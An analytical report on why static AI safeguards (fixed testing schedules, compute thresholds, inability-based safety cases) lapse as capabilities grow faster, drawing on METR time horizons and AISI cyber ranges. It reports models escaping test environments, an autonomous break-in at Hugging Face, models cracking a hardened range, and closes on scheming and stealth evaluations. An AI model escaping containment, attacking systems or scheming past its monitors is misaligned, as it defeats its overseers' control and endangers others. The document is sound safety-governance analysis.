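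A loop that passes the threshold may not raise every ability equally. It needs only the skills that improve algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues expect these to grow first, along with skills at other tasks whose results are easy to check. Hacking uses many of the same skills. Chan and colleagues note that progress in biology may depend more on slow real-world feedback. So a developer could see its margin for cyber abilities shrink well before its margin for biological ones.

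### When a small contribution matters

Much of the field's progress came from small savings. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is equivalent to about 650 successive savings of 1%, or one every four days. The contest to train a small language model quickly shows the same pattern. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 steps made training 33 times as fast, an average of about 4% a step. Contributors needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. AI agents had contributed little.

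How much work savings take and how often they are found matter more than the size of any one of them. A 1% saving that took an engineer months is almost negligible, but a machine that finds one every few days would roughly match the field's historical pace. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, its early successes predict little about later ones, because the apples it picks don't help it reach higher.

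Whether a gain threatens a testing schedule depends on the slack between tests. In the earlier example, a model is five months from a threshold and the developer tests every four months, which leaves one month of slack. A single 1% saving uses up at most two days, and it would take about 13 such savings to use up the month. A large gain can use it up without any feedback. In the example where AI doubles research effort once, efficiency ends up twice as high as it would have been, a lead worth about seven and a half months of algorithmic progress. The speed-up fades, but the model may have passed the threshold by then.

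An observer would need the savings from several consecutive model generations, and the resources spent finding each, to tell a small one-off gain from the start of a compounding one. Google has published only one such saving for Gemini's training time, the 1% reduction from 2025.

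## What makes a safeguard static

Faster AI development weakens a safeguard only if the safeguard depends on capability staying the same. A static safeguard depends on this because it is based on a capability measurement that nobody repeats until a set date or event.

The capability that a safeguard treats as fixed can be the model's own, the skill of the attackers a filter has to stop, or the power of the tools that users connect to a model. A rule can also have a fixed assumption built into it, such as how much computing it takes to reach a given ability.

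"Static" describes how people maintain a safeguard. The same filter is static at a company that tests it once a year, but not at one that tests it against new attacks every day. A static safeguard can still be adequate if its margin is wide enough to last until the next test. Some protections, such as deleting a model's weights, fall outside the definition because they do not depend on how capable the model is or might have become.

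### The tested checkpoint and the best current model

Take the earlier example of a model that scores 40 when the threshold is 60, and suppose that the developer ran the test on a January checkpoint. The scores of its newest checkpoints rise by 4 points a month. In June, the developer might still make any of these claims:

- The January checkpoint scored 40 on the January test.
- The January checkpoint cannot cause the harm.
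- None of the company's models can cause the harm.

The January checkpoint's score won't change, but its capabilities are less certain because someone may find better prompts or build better tools for it. In June, the company's newest checkpoint reaches 60, so the company can no longer make the same claim about all its models, even if nobody has tested the new checkpoint yet.

An evaluation can therefore stay accurate for the tested checkpoint but become out of date for the developer's best current model. Which model matters depends on the safeguard. A filter on a public chat service has to work on the released model, so a test of that model is the right evidence. Security against theft has to protect the most capable model the company holds. AI help with development widens the gap between the two models. If scores rose by 8 points a month instead of 4, after five months the best model would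 be 40 points ahead of the tested one instead of 20.

### What each kind of safeguard holds fixed

A company can leave a deployed model's weights unchanged for a year while users connect it to better search tools, longer memory and programs that retry failed steps. If the company decided at the start that the model needed no extra protection, it assumed that elicitation and the surrounding system would stay fixed.

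Developers recognized early that a model could gain dangerous abilities after training. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) required stronger security and misuse protections for models at a level called ASL-3. A model reached that level if it had certain dangerous abilities, or if it could gain them through fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools or other work costing less than 1% as much as its training. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI likewise planned to use tailored prompts and specially fine-tuned models in its tests, so that the results would describe the "worst known case".

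Both allowances cover only techniques that the testers know. Anthropic's definition refers to the best ones it was "aware of at the time", so it does not cover a cheap tool that someone invents six months later. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), testers also try to add the scaffolding and computing power of the systems that people will probably build with the model. This relies on a forecast, which faster development makes harder to get right.

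A wide margin can compensate for weak elicitation. In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of Anthropic's 2024 policy changes, an employee who had worked on the update conceded that there had been significant under-elicitation, but said the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have taken them across. But the margin also has to cover growth until the next test. If a model appears to be 20 points below a threshold and weak elicitation hides 10 points of its capability, growth of 4 points a month will take it to the threshold in two and a half months instead of five.

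A misuse filter tuned against last year's attackers is built for a fixed adversary, so it can become less effective as attackers learn new ways around it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its original Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content. By itself, this standard would be static, because a new trick might work equally well against the original filter and its replacement. Anthropic therefore also keeps reassessing the threat, using simulated attacks, rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, and intelligence about real attackers, but it says it cannot guarantee that these measures will work against "continually adaptive attackers".

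The adversary of an isolation environment can be the model inside it. Suppose engineers build one for a model that cannot find unknown software flaws, and a service within it has such a flaw. The environment will work until they put in a model that can find the flaw. After models escaped from test environments in 2026, OpenAI stopped relying on isolation alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of its strongest models continuously trying to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be kept apart from. OpenAI also recommends attacking the environment with checkpoints from frontier training runs, subject to a safety analysis, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The model in training can later become more capable than the checkpoint that attacked its environment, so developers have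 to repeat the attack as the run goes on.

A legal duty that begins only at release rests on the assumption that the surrounding system stays fixed, with the model remaining inside the company and able to do little harm there. If a company releases a model in January and nothing more until December, the duty covers only the January model for eleven months, however capable the company's internal models become. Company policies can have the same gap. When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds, the company requires measures such as filters and user checks only before external deployment. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. For models that can greatly speed up AI research, however, it also requires protections before high-risk internal deployment.

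### How better algorithms weaken a compute threshold

Some rules apply to any model trained with more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. Such a threshold is easy to apply because nobody has to test the model, but it assumes a fixed link between compute and capability. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, an ability that took T operations when the rule was written takes only

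T / g^t

after t years. Pre-training efficiency has grown about threefold a year by the estimate in the previous section. At that rate, an ability that once took 100 units of compute takes about 33 units after one year, 11 after two and 4 after three. A developer that always trains with a tenth of the limit would reach the ability that the rule-makers had in mind after

ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

without ever being subject to the rule. The answer is sensitive to the growth rate. With the 1.5-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and others measured at small scale, the same developer would need about 5.7 years. A threshold may therefore remain useful for longer against small developers than against companies just below the limit.

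AI help does not always weaken such a threshold. AlphaEvolve's tiling rule let Google's chips perform the same operations in less time, so the operation count for a given model did not change. A company that used the saved time for a larger run might even cross the threshold sooner. A better training method does weaken the threshold, because it reaches the same ability with fewer operations. If the threshold were set in chip-hours or money instead, faster kernels would weaken it too.

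Extra computing at the time of use also escapes a count of training operations.

Rule-makers could lower the limit to a third of its value every year. This would keep up with efficiency at its present pace but fall behind if AI help made progress faster. If efficiency began to grow ninefold a year, the limit would be three times too high after one year and nine times too high after two. Rule-makers could also base the limit on effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. This accounts for better algorithms, but outsiders cannot easily check the efficiency figure because it comes largely from the developer's own experiments.

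### Retesting rules in the early frameworks

The first company frameworks used effective compute to decide when to test again. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. Anthropic explained its version as a set of if-then rules: if a model shows certain dangerous capabilities, the company will not release it or train a more powerful one until certain safeguards are in place. These rules work only if the company notices when a model has those capabilities.

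Anthropic's original policy, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. The company's early method included a sixfold buffer between a model that passed and the threshold. A fourfold rise would reduce that buffer to a factor of 1.5 by the next test.

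OpenAI's rule from December 2023 was stricter about compute. As *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes it, the company would evaluate all its frontier models at every twofold increase in effective compute during training. In its first framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

The faster effective compute grows, the more often such a rule requires a test. Anthropic explains a doubled pace of progress with an example in which compute and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double that pace, two years of growth happen in one, and effective compute grows 81-fold. The table gives the time between tests in both cases.

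| Test after a rise in effective compute of | Growth of 9x a year | Growth of 81x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2x (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 4x (Anthropic, 2023) | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 6x (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

When progress doubles its pace, rules based on growth in effective compute automatically halve the time between tests. A calendar rule keeps the same interval. In six months, effective compute grows threefold at the slower pace, which fits within a sixfold buffer, but ninefold at the doubled pace, which exceeds it. Companies still needed calendar rules because effective compute can miss gains from fine-tuning and tools.

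In October 2024, Anthropic relaxed its calendar rule from three months to six months of accumulated post-training improvements but kept the fourfold trigger. It had found that testing every three months forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and better methods. It also dropped the fixed sixfold buffer because it judged the science of evaluation too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Instead, it required informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's results.

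Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the version in force since July, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with test results and an assessment of its safeguards. The report covers all publicly deployed models, and any internal models that Anthropic has judged to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. Anthropic wants these reports to remain "applicable over several months". Each report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so its information may be about seven months old when the next one appears.

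Some developments require an update in between. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of the same two kinds. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, so the deadline does not apply to growth that nobody has noticed.

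The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework relied on automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, as its models approached or crossed thresholds in a document largely from 2023. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal deployment, or from internal to external deployment. It evaluates both the model and the safeguards at each stage.

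A review between stages does not by itself catch capability gains during a long training run, so OpenAI has also tied some protections to capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Google DeepMind now carries out a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, although it can exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It repeats the assessment before releasing a later version if the model has improved enough to undermine the case for accepting its risks. The company checks for such improvement by comparing checkpoints after post-training runs, and may use lighter tests. It also sets "alert thresholds" below the dangerous level, which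 are meant to give a warning if a model could reach that level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds. These adjustments directly address the problem of static safeguards, but the framework doesn't require them.

### The case for fixed rules

Fixed rules are clear and auditable. An auditor with a company's records can tell whether six months have passed since the last test, but would find it much harder to tell whether staff should have concluded that a model had "meaningful new capabilities" or that a buffer was no longer adequate. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes several of the recent changes but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the 2024 revision, similarly objects to Anthropic's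 promise to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due, and calls for a commitment to complete one at least every six months.

Fixed rules are also harder to relax under pressure. Shortly before a launch, a company has a strong incentive to decide that a new version doesn't need another full test. The Decoder cites reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not increase. That condition may be sound, but OpenAI itself judges whether the exception is justified.

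A company can still change a written rule. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause scaling whenever its safety procedures fell behind. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But because the earlier promise was explicit, anyone can compare the two versions and see what the company gave up. The move from three months to six was equally visible. If staff had instead decided in a few cases that a test could wait, outsiders might never have known.

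Anthropic loosened its rules because a short deadline can produce many shallow tests and a prescribed method can become outdated. It also found lists of specific controls for future models "overly rigid", and now prefers to state what a developer must show about the risk.

A safeguard can follow a fixed rule and still adapt when progress speeds up. A rule that requires testing after every fourfold rise in effective compute leads to earlier tests when capability grows faster. Its weakness is that the developer measures the growth. A calendar date is easier to verify but does not respond to growth. Anthropic's original policy used both so that it did not rely on either alone.

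Safety cases are a more flexible alternative because a developer can revise the argument as models and safeguards change. Without a fixed rule for when to reopen the argument, though, a safety case can become static too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends safety cases partly for their flexibility, but lists when and how to update them after deployment as an open research question. In September 2026, OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and said that each new level of capability brings complexity that makes a rigorous case difficult, according to The Indian Express.

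## How long a capability evaluation stays valid

The length of task that AI systems can complete has tended to double at fairly regular intervals, whereas the earlier example of a testing schedule used scores that rise by a fixed number of points a month. When an ability doubles this way, the margin is a ratio rather than a difference, and a short formula converts it into months.

### From a margin to a number of months

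Let C be the capability that the test measured, K the threshold and D the doubling time. After t months, the developer's best model has a capability of

C × 2^(t/D)

which reaches K when

t = D × log₂(K/C)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between C and K, so a model at half the threshold is one doubling away and a model at a quarter is two.

The margin has to last until the next test, and then until the developer has run that test and acted on the result. If I is the interval between tests and L is this delay, the safeguard holds only if

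D × log₂(K/C) > I + L

Running the test takes up part of the delay. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says evaluating one model typically takes at least one to two weeks, because staff have to set up access, choose suitable tools, restart failed runs and check for cheating. If the model is too close to the threshold, the developer also needs time to build and check stronger protections.

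The table applies the formula to a model at a quarter of the threshold, using three doubling times from METR's data. In this example, the developer tests every six months, the longest gap that Anthropic allows between its Risk Reports, and needs two months to test and respond, so the margin has to last eight months.

| Doubling time | How long the margin lasts | Compared with the 8 months needed | How long it lasts if the test missed half the model's capability |
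|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 6 months to spare | 7 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | Nothing to spare | 4 months |
| 89 days | About 6 months | About 2 months short | About 3 months |

At a doubling time of 89 days, the model crosses the threshold after 178 days, a few days before the next test even begins.

The last column allows for measurement error. If a model is twice as capable as its score suggests, the margin shrinks by one doubling time, and the safeguard fails in all three cases. For the safeguard to last eight months despite such an error, the model's score could be no higher than about 23% of the threshold at the seven-month doubling time, an eighth at four months, or a thirteenth at 89 days.

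The developer could also keep the model at a quarter of the threshold and test more often. With the same error and two-month delay, it would have to test every five months in the slowest case, every two months in the middle one, and more than once a month in the fastest. Each month cut from the delay would let the developer wait a month longer between tests.

The formula uses the speed of growth, whatever its cause. If a developer's models doubled in capability every four months purely because it bought more chips, the same eight-month limit would apply, so a static safeguard can lapse without any AI self-improvement. AI help matters here only because it can shorten the doubling time.

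### METR's time horizons

The seven-month figure dates from March 2025, when Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and others at METR introduced the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a frontier model, had a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though growth might have accelerated in 2024.

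To estimate a horizon, METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do many of them against the clock. A model then attempts each task several times. METR assumes that its chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

and finds the values of h and β that best fit the results. The chance is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

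A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, a more than tenfold difference, or over three doublings. A developer therefore has to express C and K at the same success rate, and the right rate depends on the harm. For example, an attacker who can try again after a failure may not need a model that works 80% of the time.

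In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. It found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024 (METR, 2026). The 89-day figure is partly due to the change of tasks, since the old set gave 109 days for the same period. In the worked example, a doubling time of 109 days instead of 89 would make the margin last 40 days longer.

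In March, METR fixed a mistake in its fitting method that had made the curves too shallow. The fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones (METR, 2026). The 89-day figure predates this correction, so the true doubling time was probably somewhat longer. The four-month figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI refitted METR's data at 80% success and found a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or four months when it included Claude Mythos Preview.

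Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR's error ranges often extend a factor of two in each direction, mainly because the results depend on which tasks happen to be in the set, and a few tasks can change them considerably. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on all the tasks but only 7 hours and 11 minutes on those METR had kept private. METR found no sign of cheating, but the model did unusually well on a few public tasks about optimising code.

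The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 5.5 times the central estimate of 12 hours, or almost two and a half doublings. A model at a quarter of the threshold has a margin of only two doublings. Most of the alternative calculations that METR tried lowered its estimates for recent models, so 12 hours is more likely to be too high than too low. But a developer planning a test schedule has to allow for the upper end, because underestimating a model can let a safeguard lapse.

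The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set. None of METR's tasks would take a person more than 30 hours, and only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have times from people who completed them, while the rest have estimates. In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) called even the enlarged set "nearly saturated". In May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts that model at roughly 16 hours, which is at that limit.

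A saturated test gives only a lower bound for C, so the formula gives only the longest the margin could last. Suppose the threshold is a horizon of 64 hours and the test shows only that a model's horizon is at least 16 hours. At a four-month doubling time, the margin lasts at most eight months, and it may already be gone. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

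### AISI's cyber tests

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of self-contained hacking tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

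A developer with a model at a quarter of its cyber threshold in November 2025 would have expected the margin to last 16 months, until March 2027. The February estimate shortened this to a little over nine months, until around the end of August 2026. Annual testing would have seemed frequent enough under the first estimate and too infrequent under the second, even though the model had not changed.

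The February estimate is fairly stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. But AISI's task set has the same ceiling as METR's. Its longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

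The limit lets AISI compare models over time and so estimate D. It also makes C too low for judging safety, because a real attacker can pay for more tokens. Someone who puts both of AISI's numbers into the formula would therefore overestimate how long the evaluation stays valid.

AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into over many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer checkpoint did so in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could be chance. But the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved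 before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that its estimates can change meaningfully with later versions of the same model, without a new release.

Both ranges were small, undefended networks, so AISI spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December 2026, AISI announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. On AISI's February trend, cyber horizons would have more than doubled while AISI was building the test.

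The result does not mean that these models can break into any well-protected company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that the network had automated defences but nobody to respond to an attack, and that some standard Windows protections were off. A fault in a router also let the models reach internal systems that should have been closed to them at the start. However, AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and better tools or a larger budget could have improved them.

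The jump from no successes to success in every completed run is the most worrying result for a testing schedule. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero could mean it was close to solving the range or far from it, so the score gave no value of C from which to calculate a margin. A perfect score can't rise any further, but falling costs can still show progress. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

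CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI had been raising its forecasts throughout 2026 and that progress still exceeded them. If growth is accelerating, an evaluator that uses the latest measured doubling time will keep overestimating how long its results stay valid.

### Gains without retraining

The formula so far leaves out gains that an existing model can get from better tools or prompts. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed five kinds of improvement: tools such as a web browser, better prompts, scaffolding, methods that pick the best of several answers, and extra training on generated data. They compared these by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same gain. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training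 compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. When fine-tuning was needed, it usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a fivefold gain equals at least a year of that growth, and a twentyfold gain equals about two years. These figures describe 2023 models, and each technique helped with only some tasks, so a developer cannot simply add the gains together or assume they apply to a dangerous ability. But they show how much a test could miss if testers used none of these techniques.

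A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version, in which the model loses its reasoning after every move, and 99.9% with a harness that let it keep that reasoning. The weights were the same in both runs. More compute at inference also helps. AISI lets models use up to 100 million tokens on its ranges, 40 times the limit in its smaller tasks, and expects they would do even better with more.

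Some software changes matter less. When METR moved its tests to a different evaluation system, with different scaffolds, results on its enlarged task set changed only slightly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon, for example, went from 56 minutes to 57. But both systems were competent and general-purpose, so the comparison provides little evidence of what a purpose-built tool could add.

A developer can allow for such gains with another term in the formula. Let e be the factor by which the test might understate the model, and let g be the factor by which better tools, prompts or larger budgets might raise its capability before the next test. The safeguard then holds if

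D × log₂(K / (C × e × g)) > I + L

If e and g are both 2, a model at a quarter of the threshold has no margin left, whatever the doubling time. For a released model whose weights stay the same, g is the only source of growth, so the developer can ignore the doubling time and check only whether K/C is larger than e × g. Security against the theft of a company's best model has to allow for both g and the growth measured by the doubling time.

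### Objections to using these trends

METR's time horizons measure performance on self-contained tasks with clear goals that a computer can check, not harm. METR finds that models do worse on messier tasks and when people grade the whole result. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do a day of an experienced professional's work, much less carry out an attack. In January, a main contributor to METR's original paper warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions from them that the evidence does not fully support (METR, 2026).

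If real work is harder for a model than test tasks, the developer can allow a longer margin, but usually only by a one-time amount. For example, if real attacks are ten times as hard for the model as test tasks of the same length, the developer can set the test threshold ten times higher. This adds 3.3 doublings to the margin, or about 13 months at a four-month doubling time, but the margin still shrinks as fast as before.

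It would make a bigger difference if real-world ability also grew more slowly. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that it does. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that models there handle much shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If dangerous abilities grow this slowly too, margins will last much longer than the table suggests. But Naam's data come from the companies' own research work, which may be a poor guide to hacking, where a model can often check whether an attack has worked.

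Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. If those people were slow by the same factor on every task, all the horizons would be too long but the doubling time would be correct. If the error grew with task length, the doubling time would be wrong too, and METR has the fewest human timings for its longest tasks.

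Growth is also uneven across skills. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall on the Epoch Capabilities Index and set a record of 170 on mathematics, but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, at very different absolute levels. A developer therefore needs a separate C, K and D for each harm. If two abilities are both at a quarter of their thresholds, one that doubles every four months has a margin of eight months, and one that doubles every year has a margin of two years. The fast doubling times from METR and AISI are for software and hacking, so applying them to biological weapons would require data from biology.

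Finally, frontier capability often rises in jumps, when a new model is ready, rather than steadily. Opus 4.6 had twice the estimated horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. At a four-month doubling time, that is four months of growth in two. Between jumps, a margin can last longer than the formula predicts, because the best available model stays the same. A developer can protect itself by requiring a margin larger than any jump it has seen, in addition to the allowance for steady growth. This works only where the size of a jump can be measured, which was not possible for the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy.

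## Arguments that a model is unable to cause harm

In the inability argument of a safety case, the developer argues that the model could not cause the harm even if nothing stopped it. A score below a threshold is not enough to show this. The developer also has to argue that the test measured the right ability and that attackers could not get much more out of the model than the testers did. An inability argument depends more directly on limited capability than any other argument for safety, so growth in capability threatens it first.

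Safety cases come from sectors such as energy and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that fixed design rules made developers think hard enough about what could go wrong. In a safety case, the developer must argue that the system is safe enough, and reviewers assume it is unsafe until the argument convinces them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* lists four components: objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. An objective might be to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people below one in ten million. The scope includes the version of the system and the time for which the case is valid, so faster development affects this component most directly. Critics in other industries object that safety cases can create a false sense of assurance because good ones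 are hard to write and review.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument by comparing an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant. In a control argument he is in jail, in a trustworthiness argument he does not steal, and in a deference argument the head of the security company vouches for the diamond's safety. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to start with inability and move to the other arguments as systems became more powerful. They rate dangerous-capability tests as practical and potentially strong evidence, but weak in scalability. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some dangerous abilities too.

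### The cyber template, claim by claim

In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AISI show how one could argue that a model is unable to cause harm through hacking. They split the main claim, that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. They also list defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

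The argument starts with risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a person without technical skills uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the AI model could not raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Goemans and colleagues advise testing at least the easiest risk models, because an AI model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with anything harder. This saves work, but once an AI model can help the non-expert, the developer still doesn't know whether it could help a professional, and has to build a new argument with harder tests.

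The list of risk models can also go out of date. Developers cannot test for kinds of attack that nobody has imagined, so the template relies instead on monitoring, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. But harm could occur before anyone responds, and companies have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues left attacks by AI systems acting on their own to later research because such abilities were still speculative. Less than two years later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in an attack that a developer still using the 2024 list would have had no test for. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were both involved.

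Testers cannot let a model attack a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set tests whether it can find weaknesses, and another whether it can exploit them. Failure is evidence of inability only if the tasks predict real ability and the pass mark matches what an apprentice can do. Ideally, the developer sets the pass mark by having people of different skill levels attempt the same tasks. One reason to doubt this argument is that commercial pressure gives evaluators a reason to pick tasks the model does badly on.

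Proxy tasks support an inability argument only while the model fails them. Once it passes, the developer needs harder tasks to make the argument, even though passing does not prove that the model could attack a power grid. Harder tasks take time to build. AISI spent five months building its hardened range after models had completed the earlier ranges. During those months, a developer with only the old tasks would have had no inability argument, whether or not its model was dangerous.

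The developer then runs the tests and claims that the model stayed below the apprentice's level. In an automated test, the model works as an agent, while in a human uplift study, people attempt the tasks with its help. Goemans and colleagues want several such set-ups, depending on the risk model, because a skilled attacker might build an agent that achieves more than the attacker could by chatting with the model. Uplift studies are expensive and difficult to do well, so a developer is unlikely to repeat one for every new version. If new versions come out faster, the automated results may be the only current ones, and the uplift results will describe an older version.

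A low score is also weak evidence of inability unless the testers brought out the model's best performance. At the most demanding standard, they repeatedly refine prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort brings little improvement. They also follow public leaderboards to learn about new techniques. But some developers keep their improvements secret, and a state may have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on. Goemans and colleagues address both problems with conservative thresholds, which in effect widen the safety margin.

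Growth between tests uses up that same margin. A margin wide enough in January to allow for a state's private data may be gone by June because public tools have improved. The elicitation claim can therefore become false even if the model, the tasks and the score stay the same.

If every claim holds, the developer can conclude that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template treats each claim as true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities in future. Suppose the argument needs five claims, about the risk models, the tasks, the pass marks, the results and the elicitation, and each is independently 95% likely to be true. The chance that all five are true is about 77%. If several months of fast progress lower each figure to 90%, the chance falls to 59%, even though no single claim looks much weaker. That leaves a 41% chance that the argument fails, but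 the chance of harm may be far lower, since a model can be harmless even if the developer's argument is faulty.

An argument that a model is unable to cause harm can be unsound from the start, be sound at first but later stop holding, or become impossible to test. More frequent testing helps catch an argument that has stopped holding, but not one that was always unsound, because a badly designed test produces the same wrong result each time.

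### A Google DeepMind case, reworked

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. It argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it had both stealth at the level of the best humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. Tests on Gemini 2.5 were meant to show that the model did not have both.

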